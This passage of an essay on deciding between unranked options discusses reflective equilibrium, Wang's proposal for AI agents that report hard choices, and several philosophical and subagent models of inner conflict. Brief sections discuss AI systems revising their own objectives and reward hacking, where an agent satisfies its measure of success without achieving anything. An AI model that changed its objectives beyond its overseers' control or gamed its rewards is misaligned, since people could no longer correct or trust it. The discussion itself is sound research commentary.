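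The starting point more directly influences which side wins. In another example, the agent begins with the negation of sentence 6 instead of sentence 6, and the tie disappears. The best combination now has sentence 1 as its principle, and the agent gives up sentence 7. If the student really does believe that he may leave a parent alone in an emergency, this is a good reason for him to leave, one he might not have noticed without the exercise. But the model counts sentences and doesn't account for how strongly the agent holds them. If a student wrote one conviction about his mother as two sentences, dropping it would count as two losses, so the result can depend on wording, as it did when an agent bargained between its commitments.

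Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't show that the starting point was good. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if a combination has the highest score for some starting point, an agent that already holds that combination's commitments can reach it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). Every agent in a community reaches an equilibrium in their model, but they found that the community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria. This suggests that reflection often preserves differences between agents instead of removing them.

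### Letting preferences about preferences decide

The three criteria in this model come from its designers, but the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a standard that comes from the agent itself. In a 2019 research agenda, he asked how an AI system could construct a utility function from one person's inconsistent preferences. The system would collect the person's *partial preferences*, which compare a few situations with everything else held fixed, and put them on a common scale with weights. It would adjust the weights using the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how to combine them. A default method would fill in whatever the meta-preferences left open.

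If the student wishes he were less moved by revenge, Armstrong's proposal would give less weight to his commitment to the fight, and he would stay. The change would not be arbitrary, since he wanted it before the conflict arose. He was also not in a deadlock, because he could use that wish to decide between his commitments. The proposal is most useful when a conflict looks like a deadlock only because the agent has considered its options but not its attitudes to its own motives.

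Meta-preferences can conflict as well. The student may wish to be a son who never abandons his mother and also a man who never uses his family as an excuse. He may also wish that he paid less attention to such wishes. Giving each meta-preference a weight repeats the original problem one level up, like the earlier regress of rules for choosing rules. Where no meta-preference applies, or they are evenly matched, the outcome depends on Armstrong's default, whose scale and weights need the same justification as those used in bargaining. Armstrong aimed for a result that the person would find adequate and did not claim that only one way of combining the preferences was correct. That is a reasonable aim for someone designing an assistant, who has to end the regress somewhere, but it gives a student who finds both outcomes adequate no reason to choose between them.

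### Why an optimiser can't detect unranked options

An agent has to recognise that it doesn't rank two options before it can try to resolve the conflict. Wang argues in a paper revised in 2026 that current AI agents can't do this, because their designers build them to optimise. The usual way to optimise for several objectives is to give each a weight and maximise the sum. A self-driving car, for example, may choose its path by a single cost that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios. Any two paths then have either different costs or the same cost, so the car can never find them unranked, although nobody claims that its weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk.

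The main alternative is *Pareto optimisation*, which lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Researchers used it to compare hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They plotted results such as total deaths and regional differences in access, and left policymakers to choose among the policies on the resulting list. Wang objects that such a list mixes cases where people have a clear preference with cases where they are indifferent. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both appear on it because the cake is better on taste, even though almost everyone would clearly prefer to prevent the Holocaust. Two baskets of fruit can also both appear on it when a shopper is exactly indifferent between them.

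This argument depends on the agent having preferences beyond its separate objectives. The student in the original numerical example has none, so any two options on the list with different scores are unranked for him, and a program could easily report this. It could not easily report the same for the shopper, who knows how many oranges make up for an apple.

Wang rejects some other possible signs of a hard choice. *Policy entropy*, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over actions, is high when the agent is uncertain or indifferent as well as when options are unranked. A large language model can describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards it as predicting what a decision-maker would write, not weighing its own objectives. That description fits an adviser better than an agent that carries out tasks. Wang accepts that one may treat such agents as decision-makers, but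 notes that researchers studying their preferences assume that they either rank any two options or are indifferent. Wang doubts that behaviour alone could show that an agent neither ranks two options nor is indifferent between them, but applying the small-improvement test to its repeated choices would provide some evidence.

According to Wang, the inability to detect unranked options causes three problems for developers who want AI systems to act on human values.

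- Experts might agree with certainty that no exact exchange rate between fairness and efficiency is correct. A system that needs an exact rate can't represent what they agree on.
- People would distrust someone who settled the choice of Sartre's student with ease, and may distrust a machine for the same reason.
- Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating. A system trained on such choices can't tell these cases apart, so it may learn preferences that nobody has.

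The argument from distrust is the weakest, and Wang concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that never treats a choice as hard. The problem with training data seems more serious, because it would put false information into the system's objectives.

### An ensemble that must be unanimous

Wang suggests a remedy that builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea of a jury in one person's head. The agent would contain several reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to trade them off. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores two options equally, the agent is indifferent between them. If the models rank the options differently, the agent reports a hard choice. The following table applies this to the student's case, using two models that give commitment 1 weights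 of 0.4 and 0.6.

| Options | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B, by 6 to 4 | A, by 6 to 4 | unranked |
| A+ or B | B, by 6 to 4.4 | A+, by 6.6 to 4 | unranked |
| A+ or A | A+, by 4.4 to 4 | A+, by 6.6 to 6 | A+ preferred |
| E or A | E, by 7 to 4 | E, by 7 to 6 | E preferred |

The ensemble passes the small-improvement test and, unlike the student's original rule, ranks the compromise E above A. Wang has proposed it but not built or tested it. It would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model.

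The range of weights now determines which choices count as hard. If the models gave commitment 1 weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they would disagree about E and A as well. Somebody has to set the range, and a narrow one would hide conflicts while a wide one would report them everywhere. The ensemble also can't show why its members disagree. Wang distinguishes it from *robust optimisation*, which assumes that a correct set of weights exists but is unknown, whereas the ensemble assumes that none exists. Two ensembles with the same weights would give the same reports under either assumption, so the distinction depends on what the designers assumed. Wang finds a similar fault with entropy, although the ensemble at least separates unranked options from equal ones.

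### Whether AI systems should change their objectives

An agent that detects a hard choice still has no preference. Its designers could make it choose at random or switch off all but one of its reward models, but neither would give it a preference formed by deliberation. Wang argues, from expert opinion rather than proof, that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives as people revise their desires and priorities. Some systems make limited changes to their own reward models, but only under higher-level learning rules that people wrote for their own purposes. One could question how much the origin of these rules matters, since people don't choose the upbringing that shaped how they deliberate. Wang answers that human self-revision doesn't usually serve the purposes of a higher authority.

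Even if designers could build such an agent, Wang sees strong reasons for caution. An agent that can change its objectives may pursue ones that people reject. It needs only limited freedom to settle a hard choice, but it may be difficult to separate limited freedom from full freedom. Perhaps people should make some decisions about whose interests come first, however capable the machine is. Developers already struggle to explain what AI systems do, and this would become harder if the systems' objectives could change.

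The case in favour is that the alternatives don't always work. Wang reports that Chang would have a machine stop at a hard choice and wait for a person. A car that did this in traffic would be dangerous, and in fast trading or medical care, waiting could defeat the purpose of using a machine. A random choice is quick and may be fair, but Wang thinks it makes an agent less accountable because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal states and its actions. If some AI agents ought to be accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve them. Wang calls this a big "if" and reaches no overall verdict, but proposes that researchers weigh these gains against the risks.

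The argument from accountability seems weaker than the safety concerns. An agent that adopts a policy of drawing lots can answer for the policy, and so can the people who built it, even if nothing explains the particular result. An agent that revised its objectives in an exact deadlock would also have no reason for the direction of the change, and the revision could affect later choices that were never hard. When there is time to ask a person, that person may be as deadlocked as the machine, but can add a willingness to take responsibility for the decision and live with its consequences.

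## Remaining one agent while the conflict lasts

A student who neither revises his conflicting commitments nor learns anything new will keep both. Even if he has already acted, on a coin toss or a default, he still cares about the side he didn't choose. Two influential arguments suggest that something is wrong with him as an agent, apart from any difficulty he has in deciding.

### Arguments for an undivided will

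The philosopher Harry Frankfurt began with people who disown some of their desires, such as an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. Because of this second desire, which is about the first, we can say that he stands against the drug. In what Frankfurt called *ambivalence*, a person's attitudes about his own desires conflict with each other. He wants each of two rival desires to move him and has sided with neither. Frankfurt concluded that there is then no fact about what the person really wants. He regarded ambivalence as a disease of the will, and its opposite, *wholeheartedness*, as health. He thought a divided will keeps a person from acting effectively, because he opposes whatever he does, much as contradictory beliefs keep a person from reasoning effectively.

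Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), argues that an action differs from a twitch because the agent as a whole does it. A movement produced simply by the agent's strongest impulse would not be the agent's own. To act at all, then, an agent has to unify itself by choosing on a principle that it would also follow in similar cases. Korsgaard illustrates the failure to do this with Jeremy, who has a reason for each thing he does but accomplishes nothing. He sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a bookshop because a title attracts him, then meets a friend and follows him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache, and he goes home in too much pain to study.

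Neither argument clearly covers a deadlock. Frankfurt's definition requires the conflicting attitudes to be opposed by their nature, not merely because of circumstances. The student's commitments conflict because of a war, and in peacetime he could both honour his brother and look after his mother. He also endorses both commitments without reservation, so there is a fact about where he stands. There is no fact about which option he prefers, but it would take a further argument to show that this divides his will.

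Korsgaard's argument requires a principle, but not one that ranks the options. "When my commitments deadlock, I toss a fair coin and keep to the result" applies to similar cases, and the student as a whole can adopt it, since both his commitments give him reason to prefer it to endless hesitation. Needing to settle on one course of action therefore doesn't commit him to a single ranking of what he values.

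### What forced unity can falsify

Other philosophers defend ambivalence even where Frankfurt's definition applies. Patricia Marino argued in 2011 that it is not irrational to value two things that could never exist together. Someone with such values must go without one of those things, but so must someone whose values conflict through bad luck, and nobody calls that person irrational.

Logi Gunnarsson discusses an undercover agent named Brasco who has come to value the criminal life he was sent to investigate. Brasco could reject one of his two lives and identify fully with the other, a response Gunnarsson attributes to Frankfurt. But if both lives matter to him, rejecting one misrepresents what he values. Gunnarsson therefore defends ambivalence as a response to such a conflict.

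D. Justin Coates gives an example closer to the student's, a woman torn between developing her own talents and meeting her obligations to her family. He agrees that she must settle what to do. But if she responds properly to her reasons, she will still feel the force of those that supported the other course, so she has reason to remain ambivalent after choosing.

This dispute is partly about where reasons come from. Coates assumes that a will can be more or less responsive to the reasons there are, while Frankfurt held that a person's reasons depend on what that person cares about. Coates anticipates the objection that this begs the question against Frankfurt. The disagreement hardly affects the student, who cares about both France and his mother and so has reasons on both sides under either view.

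A second disputed premise is that an agent can unify its will when it needs to. Frankfurt himself denied that an act of will is enough to end ambivalence, which puts him at odds with Chang's account of creating reasons by willing them. If Frankfurt is right, a student who declares himself wholly for France is still divided and may only have begun to misreport what he cares about.

The third is that divided values lead to divided conduct. Razinsky, in *Mental Conflict*, describes Judah, who loves his father and is a bit ashamed of him. If one person felt the love and another felt the shame, neither would be ambivalent, so Judah's ambivalence presupposes that he is one person. *On Being Wholeheartedly Ambivalent* (2014) asks whether someone can be ambivalent about his own will and still be wholehearted, and whether a narrative can integrate the two sides. The defenders seem right that conflicting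 values don't make an agent two agents. But Frankfurt's worry about effective action remains, because Jeremy's evening shows how easily such a conflict can disrupt what someone does.

### Switching every day

Suppose the student needs eight days to prepare for the journey to England (project A) and eight days to prepare to support his mother at home through the winter (project B). He has ten days, and unfinished preparations are worth nothing. As usual, finishing A scores (10, 0) and finishing B scores (0, 10).

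| Way of choosing | Days on A | Days on B | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every day | 5 | 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Start with A and switch until only one project is still possible | 8 | 2 | 10 and 0 |
| Start with B and switch until only one project is still possible | 2 | 8 | 0 and 10 |
| Plan A on the first morning | 8 | 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Plan B on the first morning | 0 | 8 | 0 and 10 |

In the first row, the student compares only the day's work. He doesn't rank a day for France against a day for his mother, so he turns to whichever he neglected yesterday, which treats his commitments evenly but fails both.

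A student who looks ahead avoids that result, but only at the last moment. If he starts with A, then on the sixth morning he has five days left, and A needs five more days while B needs six. He would finish neither if he went back to B, so he finishes A. If he had started with B, he would have finished B instead. The project he happened to start with has settled the conflict, and he has used up his two spare days.

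Michael Bratman's theory of intention explains what a plan would change. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. It settles what the agent will do, directs further thought towards the means, rules out incompatible options, and resists reconsideration. On the second morning, a student who intends A looks for a guide across the border and doesn't compare A with B again. If he did, he would find them still unranked, and his preferences would let him switch. The plan keeps him on A by stopping him from reopening the question. Finding a slightly better way to help his mother would give him no reason to reopen it, but losing every route to England would.

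The plan does not change the scores. Bratman denied that intending to do something automatically provides a new reason to do it, because people could then create reasons for foolish acts just by intending them. The student who plans A still has no reason to prefer A to B, and a plan for B would have kept him one agent equally well. The plan also doesn't settle what he should do in the next conflict. He could alternate by project instead of by day, and give his mother priority once he has returned from England, although the Axionic compiler's rule against reversing priorities would forbid this.

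One can also ask why the student should keep the plan on a morning when abandoning it would do no harm. After one day on A, nine days remain and B needs only eight, so he can switch once and still finish B. Only repeated switching would leave both projects unfinished. A choice rule that takes account of options he has already rejected would rule out such a series of switches, but it would allow the single switch. Bratman first defended stable intentions mainly by the benefits of being disposed to keep them, and later added that an agent who shuffles between options may govern himself at each moment without governing himself over time. This gives the student a reason to persist if he values self-government over time, but it is less clear that he must value it.

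### Self-control without a ranking

Keeping to the plan may take self-control, which philosophers have usually defined as following the better-ranked option despite temptation. By that definition, a student who resists going back to project B shows no self-control, since he never ranked A above it. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, instead defines self-control as sticking to an intention despite a competing motive. Koi points out that Sartre's student prefers either of his options to joining the enemy, so his values guide him even though his preferences are incomplete.

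In one of Koi's examples, Andy has time to do either the laundry or the dishes, judges them equally valuable and decides on the dishes. On his way to the kitchen he thinks of doing the laundry instead, and has to coax himself to stick with the dishes. Richard Holton, whose theory Koi develops, had found it hard to see why anyone would be tempted to switch here. Koi answers that attention can move people without any judgment of value, as when someone picks up her phone to text her mother and ends up reading a newsletter. It matters that Andy sticks with his decision, even though either chore would have been fine, because if he repeatedly failed to, he would learn that he can't rely on his own decisions.

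Koi thinks that self-control is harder without a ranking. A dieter can remind herself why she judged her health more important than cake, whereas the student can't remind himself why England is better than home. The difficulty is greatest for people who have trouble both ranking their options and staying on task, a combination Koi associates with conditions such as depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

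Defenders of the usual definition could reply that Andy follows a ranking, because he values finishing a chore above dithering. Koi objects that with enough imagination we can attribute such a background aim to anybody, and can just as easily redescribe ordinary self-control as acting against one's better judgment. But the student does seem to have such an aim, since finishing either project serves one of his commitments better than finishing neither, and serves the other no worse. He can remind himself of this when he is tempted to switch, whichever project he has begun.

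### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves. His theory starts from the finding that people and other animals discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*. In its simplest form, a reward of size *R* after a delay *D* has the present value

*R*/(1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1 per day, and let someone choose between a reward of 6 today and a reward of 10 tomorrow. Their present values are 6 and 5, so she takes the smaller one. Five days earlier, they were worth 1 and 1.43, and she preferred the larger. Her preference reverses as the smaller reward comes close.

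Now suppose that she faces this choice every five days and treats today's decision as a precedent for the next four. Taking the smaller reward all five times is worth 8.2 today, and taking the larger is worth 8.3, so she has a reason to wait. That reason depends on her expecting to wait the other times too. If she gives in today, she has evidence that she will give in again, and waiting just once achieves little. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes a trick that seems likely to weaken this kind of trust, in which a runner promises himself that he can stop at the next lamppost, then picks a stopping point further on when he reaches it.

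Ainslie's bargain protects the choice of the larger reward, which all the selves prefer when both rewards are far away. The student's selves have no such shared preference, and the policies of always choosing A and always choosing B are unranked, just as A and B are. Thinking about precedent therefore gives him a reason to choose consistently, but no reason to choose one option over the other.

Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that someone who ignored free money every Tuesday, because they didn't care about money on Tuesdays, would be annoyed on Wednesday and try to correct the habit. An agent that cared only about A on odd days and only about B on even days would want to correct itself every day, each time in the opposite direction from the day before.

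*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026) models successive selves as players in a game. Each self chooses what is best given its beliefs about what later selves will do. Even though the selves share one reward function, they can settle into a pattern that is bad for all of them, because no self can improve the outcome by changing only its own choice. The student could get stuck this way. If he expects to switch every day, a day's work on either project is wasted, so he has no reason to resist switching, and his expectation comes true. This expectation is less credible near the end of a project, since a self that needed one more day to finish A would surely finish it. The post raises a similar doubt about its own example, in which later selves would punish any departure from the pattern forever.

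The post suggests that an identity can replace such calculations. A recovering alcoholic doesn't work out how one drink would change her predictions about herself, because being sober has become part of who she is. For the student, the effect would depend on which identity he adopted. "I finish what I start" would stop the daily switching without favouring either project. "I am a soldier" would also stop it, but only by favouring the fight, so he would need a reason to adopt it. An identity can also preserve a bad pattern. In the post's example, Charlie thinks of herself as hard-working, so after a slack day she feels too guilty to go to bed early and ruins the next day as well.

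### Several subagents in one mind

In other models, the parties to the conflict exist at the same time instead of one after another. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala (2019) asks how a mind made of subagents with different goals can behave coherently, meaning that it switches to a better strategy once it becomes aware of one. He draws on a theory of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in selecting actions. In this theory, different systems send bids for or against an action, and a strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action wins.

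The bids carry different weights, and some of the heaviest come from *protectors*, subagents that guard against situations that were once disastrous. In Sotala's example, Eric learned as a child that refusing requests was unsafe. In adulthood, one protector makes him agree to too much, so a second makes him avoid people and a third makes him exhausted enough to have an excuse. Sotala thinks some of Eric's subagents still regard refusal as dangerous and the system as a whole accepts their assessment, though Eric may think he is failing to follow his own judgment.

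This explains how an agent could act as one while its parts disagree, but it doesn't fit a deadlock well. Sotala says the weighted bids amount to an implicit calculation of expected utility. Equal bids would then mean a tie, whereas the student's options are unranked. The bids could instead vary with mood and circumstances. That would explain why a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, but it would also make the student more likely to switch from day to day.

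Sotala quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky on the danger of giving any part of us full control. If the part that wants to work could turn off sleep, we would soon wear out our bodies. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* (2026), written, like the post on self-distrust, under the AI researcher Richard Ngo's mentorship, proposes that internal conflict can also help prevent an agent from satisfying its internal measure of success without achieving anything. This is a risk because the agent has access only to that measure. In its example, Alice wants to be successful but avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel less successful. She also wants her friend to think her successful, and guilt about looking like a loser may lead her to apply after all, so the conflict between her two goals makes real success more likely.

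The example supports having more than one standard, but not being inconsistent. A consistent agent that gave weight to both standards could apply for the same reason, and Alice could game both by lying to her friend. One commenter thought that people often do game their own rewards, and that when they don't, they hold back because they care about the real thing. The post's author agreed that such gaming is the default, but wanted to know why people don't take it as far as killing themselves. The idea is untested, but it suggests one risk of resolving a conflict too quickly, which is that a student eager to end the conflict may adopt whichever description of his duty is easiest to satisfy.

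*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* (2026), by the same author, describes what happens to the preference that loses. Bob is a vegan who also values harmony with his family, and these preferences rarely conflict until his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Whichever he follows, he is likely to feel guilty about the other, and the guilt may lead him to make amends by giving to an animal charity or showing his family extra gratitude. He could also end the conflict by deciding that his family are disappointing people anyway. Defenders of ambivalence distrust this kind of unity, because he would have changed his view of his family to escape the conflict.

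A commenter on the post argued that long-term motives tend to win such struggles. The morning after a party, a person who wants to be productive can promise to stop drinking, and their wish to have fun that night does little to prevent it. Both of the student's commitments concern the future, so neither has this advantage.

### Coalitions, and goals that take turns

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain over how those goals will develop. He offers this partly as an alternative to the prediction that AI systems' goals will converge on maximising something simple as the systems become more intelligent. He calls his account speculative and vague. Its main difficulty is that nobody outside the agent enforces its internal agreements, and a later self may have to give up a great deal to keep a promise made by a less informed one. Ngo tentatively answers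 by appealing to symmetry. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so all its selves may gain from a practice of keeping them.

A critic of the coalitional view might object that the subagents could draw lots for a leader, which would give the agent one complete ranking. Its defenders can answer that this wastes opportunities for compromise. They are right if E, the resistance work close to home, is available, since E scores higher than a random draw by both commitments. If only A and B are available, though, drawing a leader is as efficient as any other arrangement. A coalition of the student's two commitments would then be justified only by the expected gains from bargaining over later conflicts.

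Some critics with a background in neuroscience doubt that human goals bargain with each other. Planning several steps ahead seems to use brain systems that can follow only one line of thought at a time. These critics think goals mostly take turns directing a single planner, while the other goals only make some actions feel more or less attractive through simple associations. Defenders of subagents point to experiences such as being unable to go to bed, when tiredness and concern for tomorrow favour sleep, dread of tomorrow favours staying up, and all three seem active at once. But introspection is weak evidence here, because motives that alternated quickly might feel the same.

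If the critics are right, the student is one planner whose current goal changes, which makes him especially likely to switch between projects. While he is thinking about the fight, no second planner is looking after his mother's interests, so models in which simultaneous subagents bargain or veto fit him badly. On such a day, only an earlier decision can protect her, such as a plan he made or a promise he gave her while she was on his mind.
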